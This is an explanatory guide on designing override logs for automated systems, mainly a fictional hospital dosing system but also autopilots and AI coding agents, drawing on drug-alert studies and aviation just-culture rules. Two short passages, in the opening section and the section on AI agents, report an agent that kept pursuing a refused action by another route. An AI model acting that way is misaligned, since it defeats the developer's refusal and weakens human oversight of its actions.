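# Override logs for automated systems: how to design them, learn from them and keep them separate from discipline

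## What an override log is and why its uses conflict

An override log is a record of the times a person rejected, changed, stopped or bypassed what an automated system recommended or did. Hospitals that use prescribing software can keep one, as can airlines and companies whose staff supervise AI agents. An organisation can use the log to check that people are supervising the system and to find where the system goes wrong. But the log also contains evidence about those people, which a manager or a court may want for other purposes. Much of the difficulty in designing a log comes from this overlap, because staff who expect an override to count against them have a reason to stop overriding, or to stop explaining honestly why they did it.

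### The terms

An *automated system* is software or machinery, with or without AI, that recommends or takes an action. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers systems that follow predefined rules as well as those that learn from data. The term therefore includes both a fixed alarm that sounds above a certain dose and an AI agent, which is a program that plans and carries out a task in several steps. The *operator* is the person who works with the system and can override it. In an *override*, the operator rejects, changes, stops or bypasses what the system recommended or did, and in an *acceptance* the operator lets it stand. The *override log* stores the overrides, along with whatever a later reader needs to understand each one.

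| | Hospital | Cockpit | AI agent that asks permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | Prescribing software recommends 5 mg of a drug | An autopilot begins a descent | A coding agent asks to delete a folder |
| Operator | The doctor who places the order | The pilot at the controls | The developer who gave the agent its task |
| Override | The doctor enters 2.5 mg | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and levels off | The developer refuses, or edits the command first |
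| Acceptance | The doctor orders 5 mg | The pilot lets the descent continue | The developer approves |
| Entry in the override log | Both doses, the time, the patient's kidney results, the doctor's reason | The disconnection, with time, altitude and speed | The request, the refusal, the developer's comment |

Overrides vary in strength. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, air traffic controllers can replace an AI recommendation with their own judgement, adjust its parameters, or temporarily switch off an AI function. AI agents give users the same kind of choice very often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems in which the agent pauses and leaves a decision to the user, and most of them prompt the user about every command or call.

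An override can also fail. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it carry on by another route and could not tell whether it was still within the boundary. The refusals were still overrides. In other cases, the operator does not manage to override the system. The EDPS notes that two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, happened partly because pilots hesitated or struggled to override MCAS, which adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically.

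### How a log differs from a safety report

Luxembourg's civil aviation authority, the DAC, says in *Just Culture* that reporters should be protected because safety events generally come to light only if the staff involved report them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, requires a pilot in command to report certain significant risks within 72 hours, but even this compulsory reporting depends on the pilot coming forward.

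An override log stores the software's recommendation and the operator's response whether or not the operator would have mentioned them, and it includes routine cases as well as alarming ones.

An override log with a field for reasons combines two kinds of record. In *Accountability Capture*, a study of record-keeping around algorithmic systems, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish "passive" records, which a mechanism captures automatically, from "active" ones, which need a person to supply something. Their example of an active record is the note a programmer writes to explain a code change. In an override log, the time, the recommendation and the final action are passive, while the reason is active. An operator can't keep an override out of a working log, but can leave the reason blank, pick the most convenient option from a menu, or write something untrue. A log should therefore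 be more complete than voluntary reports about what happened, but it depends just as much as they do on candour about why.

Logging practice varies widely. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about the system. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, found that only 20% of developers who work with AI coding agents logged or audited what their agents did.

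### Three uses of one record

The running example is a fictional hospital, and all its numbers are invented. The hospital's dosing system makes 10,000 recommendations a month to 250 clinicians, 40 to each. The clinicians override 1,200 of them and accept the other 8,800. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions on which an override was possible. Here it is 12%, or just under five overrides per clinician per month. That rate isn't meant to be typical. A systematic review of medication alerts, cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), found override rates between 46% and 96%.

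One use of the hospital's log is to audit whether anybody oversaw the system. In uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, human overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for hiring systems, including how the organisation logs and traces such actions. An auditor would want the 8,800 acceptances too, although an acceptance is weak evidence that the person agreed with the system. The EDPS reports that police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of Viogén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That may mean that the tool is good, or that the officers had stopped judging for themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the same doubt about developers, who may approve one request after another out of habit or fatigue.

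Another use of the log is to learn what should change. If many of the 1,200 overrides concern one drug in patients with poor kidney function, the pharmacist who maintains the dosing rules knows which rules to check. The change needed might equally be to training, staffing or the screen that shows the recommendation.

The remaining use is in personnel decisions, to decide who is at fault. This needs no new data, because sorting the same 1,200 rows by clinician instead of by drug gives the hospital a ranking of its staff. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 74% of respondents said that their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, 51% to verify appropriate use and 31% to comply with law and regulation. 47% said that the records served to monitor or improve the performance of staff, and one respondent wrote that the purpose was "to track in case employees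 go rogue". Respondents could pick several answers, and some reported more than one of these uses. However, the survey covered records of algorithmic systems in general, so it doesn't show how often employers discipline someone over an override.

The uses of an override log are hard to keep apart. Singh and colleagues, who work at a company and have not yet reported tests of their framework, want clinical AI to learn from overrides. They describe three clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's results and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training overrides because he has never started the drug on his own and doesn't trust himself to. Another junior clinician accepts because she accepts nearly everything. If the software gives every override equal weight, and 35 of 50 clinicians override for lack of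 confidence, it will learn to stop recommending a drug that patients need. Singh and colleagues therefore propose estimating each clinician's capability in each clinical field, as a number between 0 and 1, and weighting the overrides accordingly. This makes sense statistically, but it gives the hospital a competence score for every clinician, even though the scores were created to improve the software.

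Using the log for audit creates a similar conflict. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, turns a reviewer's edit to an agent's draft into a structured event with the exact change and the reason, and an approval into a signed decision that the signer cannot later disown. The proposal presents structured overrides as useful for audit and for improving the agent. Someone preparing a disciplinary case would also ask for a permanent, signed record with a name on it.

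### An account owed to several forums

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences range from fines and disciplinary measures to bad publicity, and they can include rewards. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but Chappidi and colleagues apply the model to records of algorithmic systems, and it also fits the hospital.

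A clinician who overrides a dose may owe an account to a ward manager, to a professional tribunal and, if a patient sues, to a court. The hospital also answers to its regulator. Bovens calls this the "problem of many eyes", in which those owed an account generally want different information and apply different criteria, so they are likely to reach different judgements on the same conduct. The manager may ask whether the clinician followed policy, and the tribunal whether the decision met professional standards. Suppose the clinician hurriedly typed "wrong again" into the reason box for the pharmacist. The pharmacist will find the note useful, but a lawyer may also use it in a way the clinician did not intend.

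The model also has a "problem of many hands", where a forum cannot easily work out who contributed what to a bad result. A badly written dosing rule, a late laboratory result and an understaffed ward may all contribute to a harmful override, but the log entry contains only one person's name, and an investigation can easily start and end with that person. The EDPS warns against using supervising staff as scapegoats in this way and asks for an analysis of root causes instead.

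### How punishment damages the record

The hospital can learn from its log only if clinicians override when they see reason to and record their reasons truthfully. For example, the dosing system might recommend too much blood thinner for frail patients. If a doctor notices, halves the dose and writes that the system doesn't account for frailty, the pharmacist can correct the rule.

Now suppose the hospital opens an inquiry whenever a patient comes to harm after an override. If the doctor halves the dose and the patient has a clot, the log names her as having rejected the recommendation. If she accepts the dose and the patient bleeds, much of the blame will fall on the system. Accepting is therefore safer for her, even when she thinks the recommendation is wrong. The EDPS describes this hesitation to override and links it especially to the fear that the system will later prove right. In Poland's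 employment services, which used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, the pressure came from some local managers, who discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

The doctor can also halve the dose and give a reason that nobody will query, such as "patient preference". The patient is better off than if the doctor had accepted the recommended dose. But the pharmacist never hears about frailty, and the next doctor gets the same bad recommendation.

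This damage is hard to detect from the override count alone, because the count also falls when the system improves. If fear removes half of the hospital's overrides, the rate falls from 12% to 6%. It would fall by just as much if the supplier had corrected the recommendations that used to prompt those 600 overrides. A manager who hoped for fewer overrides will be tempted to believe that the system has improved.

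All of this can happen even if the hospital never punishes anyone, as long as staff think it might. How many of them would act on that belief is an empirical question, but 23 of Chappidi and colleagues' 100 respondents said that employees had tried to evade or push back against record-keeping.

### The case against complete protection

People should sometimes have to answer for entries in the log, because some overrides are reckless. A clinician might dismiss every warning unread, or a pilot might switch off an alarm because the noise annoys him, and the log may hold the only evidence. A hospital that had promised never to act on such entries would knowingly leave its patients in danger, and those already harmed would have good reason to object to the promise.

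Bovens gives a more general reason why these uses conflict. He counts the possibility of sanctions as part of accountability, because without it the actor merely hands over information. He argues that the prospect of sanctions can also support learning by pushing officials to look for better ways of working, but he concedes that too much emphasis on control can produce a proceduralism that hampers reflection. Fear of consequences may well restrain a clinician who ignores warnings, but it may also restrain one who halves a dose because she has looked at the patient. It is difficult to deter the first without also deterring the second.

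Even conduct that looks like individual neglect may result from management decisions. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without properly reviewing them. According to the EDPS, management had set targets that rewarded the number of notices more than their accuracy.

The usual compromise is *just culture*, which the European Parliament and Council define in their regulation on aviation reporting as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. DAC's *Just Culture Body* explains that an employer may not sanction people for reporting a safety event, or for being named in somebody else's report, unless they were grossly negligent or deliberately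 broke the rules. The protection therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as gross negligence, and by what test. The aviation rule was also developed for reports that people write, so a hospital that adopts it for an override log has to decide whether the protection extends to entries that nobody volunteered.

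## Deciding what to record and how to ask for the reason

An organisation must decide what its log records before it can protect the entries or learn from them. Two of the choices, which events count as overrides and how the software asks for reasons, are hard to change later. A hospital that changes either one after a year can no longer compare the second year with the first.

### Where an override begins and ends

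California's data on self-driving cars show how a loose definition can make counts unreliable. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads have reported *disengagements* to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California DMV (2026) describes these as incidents in which a safety driver took control because of technical failure "or other concerns". The reports it published in February 2026 cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

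"Other concerns" could cover both a car heading for a pedestrian and a driver who felt uneasy near roadworks. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and the drivers at each take over 50 times, 5 times because the system failed and 45 times as a precaution. One company reports all 50, a rate of one disengagement every 2,000 miles. The other reports only the 5 failures, a rate of one every 20,000 miles. The second company's cars look ten times as reliable, although the two fleets performed identically.

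California has since moved towards a narrower measure. The California DMV's statement of reasons for its new regulations explains that stakeholders wanted to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving itself, hoping to avoid overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The state adopted the regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Reporting now focuses on measures such as system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and companies must also supply the miles driven, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the duty to report system failures still varies with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver. Some comparisons will therefore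 remain difficult.

The narrower measure leaves out precautionary takeovers, in which a driver saw trouble coming. A hospital that wants to learn from its log needs cases like these. It can keep them by storing each kind of event under its own label and stating which labels count toward the override rate.

| What happened | Label in the log | Treatment in the override rate |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor waits 20 minutes for a blood result, then orders the recommended dose | Acceptance, with the delay | Acceptance |
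| The doctor changes 5 mg to 2.5 mg | Edit, with both doses | Override |
| The doctor orders a different drug | Rejection | Override |
| The doctor asks a senior colleague to decide | Escalation, followed by the colleague's decision | Depends on the colleague's decision |
| A warning appears beside the order and nobody responds | No response | Reported separately |
| The ward switches off a warning for a week | Bypass, with its start and end | Reported separately, with the number of warnings it suppressed |

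"No response" needs its own label in the log, along with a note of what happened by default, because the effect of doing nothing depends on the system. If an autopilot begins a descent and the pilot does nothing, the descent goes ahead. If a banner advises a lower dose and the doctor does nothing, the original order goes ahead, against the advice. In both cases, the log doesn't show whether the person noticed anything.

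Escalation also needs its own category in the log. *Keeping an Eye on AI* uses a broad notion of intervention, which includes flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system as well as correcting an output. All of these can be part of good oversight, but a doctor who flags a recommendation has not yet rejected or changed it.

The button an operator pressed can also give a wrong picture of what they did. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) studied alerts at a Saudi hospital that warn physicians when two of a patient's drugs may interact. Physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their second most common reason, at 27.1%, was that they would adjust the dose as recommended. The software counted these responses as overrides, but any physician who did adjust the dose had followed the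 alert's advice. The hospital should therefore classify each case by the final order and record the button press separately.

### The fields of an entry

Each field should help answer a question that somebody will ask, because every extra field adds to the data the hospital holds about its staff. Laws on logging and retention may require some fields.

An entry needs to record at least when the recommendation appeared and when the doctor responded. Comparing these times with the time of a blood result shows whether the doctor could have known the result. The gap between the recommendation and the response is only a weak clue to how much thought went into the decision. A two-second gap may mean that the doctor didn't read the recommendation, or that she had already seen the same false alarm five times that day.

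Recording the *system version* lets the pharmacist check whether a correction to the dosing rules worked. The version should identify the screen design as well as the rules, since moving a button could change the override rate even if the advice stayed the same.

The entry should contain the recommendation exactly as the doctor saw it, with any stated confidence. The EDPS recommends that automated systems give operators confidence scores to help them judge how reliable an output is. Doctors who override mostly when the score is low may be using it as intended, but if they override just as often when it is high, the pharmacist should find out whether the score is wrong or the doctors are misreading it. The score can only be interpreted alongside the version number. In their protocol, Shahid and colleagues treat confidence as a number that a model reports about itself, and do not claim it is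 comparable between models.

A reviewer also needs to know *what the operator could see*. An override can look foolish a week later only because the reviewer has a laboratory result that the doctor didn't have. The way the system presents its advice can also affect the decision. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. If the hospital's system displays explanations, the log should keep them, but it needn't copy the whole patient record. Shahid and colleagues advise storing sensitive material elsewhere and putting a reference in the log, together with a *hash*, a short code computed from the material and used to detect any later alteration.

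The *action taken* is the final order. If the doctor edited the recommendation, the log should include both the original and the edited version. The action should not be inferred from the reason, because a doctor who writes that she will monitor the patient may forget to order the test. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger, Nanji and colleagues, 2013) separately examined the reasons providers gave for overriding and the actions they took afterwards.

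The next item to record is whether the action was *still reversible*. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) make reversibility one of three tests for how much work to hand to an AI agent, alongside how easily a person can check the output and how much is at stake. Their test of reversibility is whether somebody can correct an error before serious harm occurs. In the hospital, a dose remains reversible until a nurse gives it. A pharmacist who sees a worrying override at 14:10 can still phone the ward if the first dose is due at 18:00.

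The *outcome* may not be clear for weeks, so the form must allow "not known". This field should record what happened to the patient, not whether the doctor was right, because a sound decision can end badly.

The log records an *operator code* instead of the doctor's name. The code lets the pharmacist tell whether 60 overrides of one rule came from 50 doctors, which would suggest a problem with the rule, or from two, who might treat an unusual group of patients. The pharmacist doesn't need the doctors' names for this, and who may link a code to a name is a separate decision.

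The remaining field is the *reason*. It causes more trouble than all the others and needs a longer discussion below.

### Why the log needs acceptances

The log should record every acceptance as well as every override, with the same fields except the reason. Suppose that doctors override the recommendations for each of two drugs 300 times in a month. In a log of overrides alone, the two problems would look equal. But if the system made 400 recommendations for the first drug and 3,000 for the second, the override rates are 75% and 10%, so the pharmacist knows to look into the first drug before the second.

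*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood, Ko and colleagues, 2007) analysed 291,890 overrides from six medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers did not collect data on how often an alert led a prescriber to cancel the order or choose another drug, so the study shows a good deal about the reasons prescribers gave for overrides, but not how often they followed the alerts.

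Some of the worst mistakes may also be among the recommendations that people accept. If a system recommends too much blood thinner for 240 frail patients and doctors halve the dose for 40 of them, the other 200 are most at risk.

Another problem is that accepting always saves time if the software asks questions only about overrides. The hospital could reduce this advantage by asking a short question, such as "What did you check?", after a random 2% of acceptances. With 8,800 acceptances a month, that is 176 questions, or fewer than one per clinician. The answers might also help an auditor tell whether a clinician agreed with the software or accepted out of habit, although clinicians can answer this question as carelessly as any other.

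### A completed entry

Here is how the fictional hospital might record the doctor who halved the dose of a blood thinner for a frail patient:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation appeared | 12 March, 14:02:10 |
| Doctor responded | 12 March, 14:03:25 |
| System version | Dosing rules 4.2, screen design 7 |
| Recommendation | Blood thinner, 5 mg twice a day |
| Stated confidence | High |
| Visible on the screen | Age 84; weight; kidney result of 3 March; nothing about falls or frailty |
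| Action taken | Edit: 2.5 mg twice a day |
| Original decision kept? | Yes, same drug at a lower dose |
| Still reversible? | Yes, until the first dose at 18:00 |
| Reason from the list | The system lacks information about this patient |
| Doctor's comment | "Very frail, two falls this month. The dose doesn't allow for that." |
| Time of the reason | 12 March, 14:03:20 |
| Outcome | Added on 11 April: no bleed or clot on record |
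| Operator code | K417 |

The pharmacist can see that the kidney result was nine days old and that the screen contained nothing about frailty. The hospital can fix both faults. The time of the reason matters because it shows that the doctor gave it before anyone knew how the patient would fare. If she had written the same words on 11 April, a reviewer would have to wonder whether the good outcome had influenced what she wrote.

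### Two existing designs

The question about whether the doctor kept the original decision comes from the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, the draft standard by Shahid and colleagues. Under the protocol, a person's change to an agent's output creates an *override artefact* containing the original output, the exact changes, the resulting version, the reviewer, the reason, searchable tags, any relevant policies and the time. An optional flag, `intent_preserved`, is true if the reviewer only refined how the agent expressed a decision, and false if the reviewer substituted a different one.

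The flag is useful because refinements and substitutions need different fixes. If most overrides are refinements, the agent is making acceptable decisions but expressing them badly, whereas if most are substitutions, the
decisions themselves are the problem.

People may disagree about how to set the flag for whether an edit keeps the original decision. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, a reviewer edits an agent's reply to a customer with a damaged order. She makes the tone warmer and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit, but her written reason covers only the tone. The example sets the flag to true, though an accountant might reasonably regard the credit as a new decision. The protocol leaves the meaning of the flag open, so the hospital would need its own rule, for example that a new dose of the same drug keeps the decision and a different drug replaces it. When one edit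 contains several changes, a flag for each would be clearer.

Process plants such as refineries also need to record when technicians bypass a *safety interlock*, an automatic function that might, for instance, shut down a pump when the pressure gets too high. Technicians sometimes have to do this to test or repair a sensor, and the plant loses the interlock's protection during that time. A typical *bypass register* records who authorised the bypass and why, when it must end, and when the interlock went back into service. It also lists the *compensating measures* used in place of the interlock, such as posting a worker at the gauge who can stop the pump by hand.

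The override artefact records a person's decision about one output after they have made it, while a bypass register covers a period, authorised in advance, when the system can't act. The hospital needs features of both. Suppose a faulty laboratory connection triggers the kidney warning for every patient, and a ward turns the warning off for a week. An ordinary log would contain one override, although it might have suppressed 300 warnings, some of them correct. The entry should therefore include the authorisation, the time when the warning will come back on automatically, and a substitute check, such as a pharmacist reading the ward's kidney results each morning.

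The software could also keep calculating the warnings without displaying them, so the hospital can later find out which ones mattered. Shahid and colleagues describe a similar "shadow" mode, intended for testing new agents, in which the log records an agent's output but nobody receives it.

Requiring prior authorisation for ordinary overrides would be a mistake, because a doctor who had to find a manager before halving a dose would often give the full dose instead.

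### Approvals, refusals and interruptions of AI agents

An AI agent that asks permission fits the hospital's form quite well, because each request has its own response. But developers can also interrupt an agent while it is working, when no request is pending, and then it isn't obvious what to divide the number of overrides by to get a rate.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon and asks permission for 20 of them. The developer refuses two requests and interrupts the agent once. She refused 10% of the requests but intervened in only 1.5% of the actions. Now suppose the next version asks permission for 100 of its 200 actions, and she again refuses two. The refusal rate drops to 2%, although she objected just as often. A company that compares agents by refusal rate will have the same problem as anyone who compared companies by disengagements. It should report refusals per request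 and interruptions per action or per hour, and state how often the agent asks.

Standing permissions complicate the count further. With some agents, a developer can approve a whole class of commands in advance, and the agent then runs them without asking. If the log records each of these commands as an acceptance, it will greatly exaggerate how much a person checked. A standing permission is more like a plant bypass than an acceptance, and the log should show who granted it, what it covers and when it ends.

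A missing answer can cause a similar error. Shahid and colleagues want a log to distinguish a person who declines to decide from one who stays silent, and both from a technical failure. Their protocol also allows an agent to ask a short question with a deadline and a default answer. If the default takes effect because the developer is at lunch, the entry must not look like an approval. The protocol also records pauses and cancellations as separate events. When somebody rolls back the work, the protocol adds a correction and leaves the earlier entries in place, so the mistake can still be studied. No protocol can establish that a person read what they approved, and Shahid and colleagues put this outside the scope of theirs.

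Developers often give their reason for interrupting an agent in their next instruction, such as "Stop, that's the wrong folder". The log can store that instruction so the developer doesn't have to fill in a form. When a developer refuses an action, the log should also link the refusal to what the agent does next, since the agent may try to reach the same result another way.

### What drug alerts reveal about the reason field

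Hospitals have asked prescribers for override reasons for many years, and there are now many recorded answers for drug-interaction alerts. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports totals from ten clinical sites in the United States for 2016. Prescribers saw 3.1 million alerts and overrode 91% of them. Every site offered a list of coded reasons, but giving a reason was compulsory at two sites and optional at the other eight.

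The lists ranged from 3 to 100 options and contained 177 different reasons in all, which Wright and colleagues sorted into 12 categories. The percentages below are shares of the 2 million overrides that came with a reason, and the last column shows how a hospital might use each answer.

| Category | Share | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | Let prescribers order the test from the alert |
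| Not clinically significant | 20% | Remove the alert or narrow it |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% | Show the patient data that bear on the risk |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 6% | Check past prescriptions before showing the alert |
| Dose adjusted | 5% | Let prescribers change the dose from the alert |
| Unrelated to drug interactions | 4% | Repair the list of reasons |
| The other six categories | 7% | Various |

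These shares are less representative than the sample size suggests, because one of the sites that require a reason supplied two-thirds of all the answers. The largest category isn't available at half of the sites. The table therefore can't show how often American prescribers in general override for each reason.

Lists of reasons for overriding a drug alert often mix plans, such as "will monitor", with criticisms of the alert, such as "not clinically significant". Both may apply, but the doctor can often choose only one. If she chooses "will monitor", the pharmacist who maintains the alerts doesn't learn whether she thought the warning was right. A better form would ask why she is overriding the alert and record separately what she does next.

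Wright and colleagues also found reasons that passed responsibility to someone else, such as "defer to pharmacist", although the software did not necessarily send the case to that person. Such an option is dangerous unless choosing it notifies the colleague and requires a response.

### A fixed list or the doctor's own words

A fixed list is quick to use and easy to count, but its options limit the quality of the answers. Of the 177 reasons, 89 had nothing to do with drug interactions, including "Patient is NOT pregnant". Many sites used a single list for every type of medication alert, in some cases because their software required it.

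Free text can capture reasons that the list's designers didn't think of, such as frailty. But somebody has to read it, because a search for "frail" will miss a doctor's entry that says "unsteady, keeps falling". Free text also puts privacy at risk. Wright and colleagues didn't collect it because they had found in earlier work that such entries often contained protected health information and sometimes passwords.

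They recommend a small number of reasons tailored to the alert, and want prescribers to be able to add a comment if they wish. For the hospital's dosing system, the list might read:

- The recommendation is wrong for this patient
- The system lacks information about this patient
- The patient already takes this dose safely
- The recommendation is reasonable, but I prefer another option
- I'm not confident enough to follow it
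- Other

The fifth option is for someone like the inexperienced nurse practitioner whom Singh and colleagues describe. He probably wouldn't choose it if his manager could read the answer.

Who the doctor is writing for matters as much as the format. Wright and colleagues list four common purposes of a reason field: to document that the prescriber knew the risk, in case of a malpractice claim; to inform the pharmacy; to make prescribers justify themselves; and to improve the alerts. They also recommend making the documented reasoning visible in the medical record. This helps the nurse who has to monitor the patient, but it may make the doctor less frank about the software. Two boxes would work better: one for clinical notes such as "dose halved because of falls", which would go in the patient's record, and one for comments on the software such as "this rule ignores frailty", which would go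 in the override log.

The software should also attach each reason to a single recommendation. In the system that Grizzle and colleagues studied, when a prescriber triggered several alerts at once, the software asked for only one comment and copied it to all of them. A good explanation for one pair of drugs could therefore be recorded for another pair as well.

### Optional or compulsory, before or after

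Across the eight sites where reasons were optional, prescribers gave one for 37% of all overrides. The rate ranged from 8% to 82%, and the sites at both extremes offered just three reasons. At the site with 100 options, prescribers gave a reason for 12% of overrides. Long lists probably discourage people from giving a reason, but offering a short list doesn't guarantee that they will.

Making the field compulsory brings the figure to a nominal 100%, but many of the responses can still be blank or unhelpful. At the Veterans Affairs centres, prescribers had to type a reason whenever they overrode a critical alert, but 53% of the responses were blank. Grizzle and colleagues suspect that the software accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key. They judged only 20% of all responses, including blanks, to be useful to the pharmacist who checks the order. Among responses with some text, about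 43% were useful. "Patient has been taking combination" was a typical failure because it didn't say whether the combination had caused any problems.

A compulsory list would have prevented the blanks, but it might have produced false reasons, which are worse. A doctor who has to pick something may take the first option, and the pharmacist can't tell that entry from a true one. A blank at least shows that the answer is missing. For a log meant for learning, an optional field is usually better, or a compulsory one with "no time to answer" on the list. The hospital can then ask a sample of the doctors who gave no reason to explain later in the day. Compulsory reasons make more sense for a few high-risk recommendations, where a colleague needs the answer before acting.

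When to ask for the reason depends on how urgent the action is. If the software asks before the order goes through, the doctor still remembers her thinking and may notice a slip. But a pilot levelling off an aircraft can't stop to fill in a form, and neither can a doctor treating a cardiac arrest. In these cases the software should let the override take effect immediately and ask afterwards, preferably before the outcome is known. In the data from Wright and colleagues, prescribers chose a reason from the "order is urgent" category for only about 0.3% of the overrides with a reason, although just four sites offered a reason in that category.

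### Whether having to justify an override improves decisions

Requiring a reason for each override could lower the override rate in two ways. A doctor who has to explain herself may look again at the kidney result and realise that the system was right, or she may accept a dose she doubts because accepting it needs no explanation.

Requiring a reason doesn't seem to strongly discourage overriding. At the two of the ten American sites where reasons were compulsory, prescribers overrode 93% of alerts, against 90% at the others. This is a rough comparison because the sites differed in their software and probably in which alerts they displayed, so it can't rule out a smaller effect. Prescribers also gave their reasons through a menu they could clear with a click, and a written justification that a manager will read might deter people far more.

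Wright and colleagues had no outcome data, so they couldn't tell whether asking for reasons made prescribing safer. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) came closer to an experiment on how to ask, having 20 prescribers use different ways of entering an override reason in a simulated system. But they changed the timing, navigation and text entry together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change. They also aimed to improve ease of use and the clinical quality of the reasons, rather than the decisions themselves.

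A better test would separate the effort of answering from the thought that the answer requires. Some hospitals already require effort without an explanation, such as typing a password to override an alert. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. A simulation experiment could include some deliberately wrong recommendations and randomly assign doctors to override with one click, a password or a written reason. If written reasons help people think, doctors in that group should reject fewer sound recommendations than the one-click group and still reject the wrong ones. If a password has the same effect, the extra effort is probably responsible. If either group accepts more wrong recommendations than the one-click group, its requirement is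 doing harm.

Until there is evidence of this kind, the hospital shouldn't count better decisions as a benefit of requiring a reason. The case for asking is stronger if someone will use the answer.

### How to recognise a failing reason field

Meaningless characters are the easiest sign to spot. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prescribers often typed a space or random characters to get past a compulsory text box. Counting very short and repeated entries will find most of these.

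On a fixed list, the equivalent is one reason that accounts for most of the overrides. Suppose "patient preference" is at the top of the hospital's list and accounts for 700 of the 1,200 overrides. The hospital can move it to the bottom for half of the clinicians, chosen at random. If those clinicians then choose it much less often than the others, many people have been picking by position. The pharmacist can also look for reasons that can't be true, such as "patient preference" for someone who was unconscious. In the American data, prescribers gave reasons unrelated to drug interactions about 85,000 times. That is the minimum number of unsuitable answers, because a relevant reason can still be false.

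Hospitals should check "Will monitor" entries separately, since this was the most common answer both at the American sites and in the Saudi hospital. If 400 entries contain it but only 90 of those patients had a relevant test in the following days, doctors either didn't intend to monitor the rest or forgot to. Forgetting endangers patients, so the hospital should look into it whether or not it wants a more accurate log.

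A manager who finds a failing field can watch a few doctors use the form, remove the options that nobody needs, and find out who reads the comments. This is more useful than ordering staff to complete the field properly, which will probably produce longer answers but not necessarily more honest ones. Wright and colleagues recommend that the team responsible for the alerts monitor such feedback regularly and reply to the people who send it. A doctor who wrote about frailty in March is more likely to write again if the pharmacist tells her in April that the rule has changed.

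## Judging whether overrides were right

Even when operators record their reasons honestly, the hospital can't determine from the log alone which overrides were right. Reviewers have to examine individual cases. An *appropriate override* is one that reviewers judge to have been right, given what the operator could know at the time.

### Why the override rate doesn't measure quality

The override rate shows how often clinicians disagreed with the system, but not whether they had good grounds. Suppose 1,200 of the dosing system's 10,000 recommendations are wrong. The override rate is 12% if clinicians override exactly those 1,200, and it is still 12% if they accept every wrong recommendation and override 1,200 sound ones.

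Researchers found a real case almost as stark in a 2013 study of outpatient prescribing. Prescribers received 157,483 alerts on about 2 million medication orders and overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed 600 of the overrides against criteria for each type of alert and judged 53% appropriate. Prescribers overrode renal alerts, which concern patients with poor kidney function, and allergy alerts at similar rates, 78.0% and 77.4%. But only 12% of the renal overrides were appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. At these rates, 1,000 alerts of each type would lead to about 690 inappropriate overrides of renal alerts and about 60 of allergy alerts.

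A three-year review at a 793-bed teaching hospital found similar results among inpatients. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. That share again varied widely by alert type, from 96.5% for allergy alerts to 2.2% for advice to substitute another drug because of the patient's kidney function. Overrides of kidney-related alerts were often inappropriate elsewhere too. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerned drugs that can damage the kidneys, reported that physicians overrode 78.2% of alerts and that 29.4% of the 289 overrides reviewed were appropriate.

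People who override often can still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates, and reviewers judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The researchers didn't review a comparison group of prescribers who rarely override, so these data don't show whether the heavy overriders' decisions were better or worse than their colleagues'.

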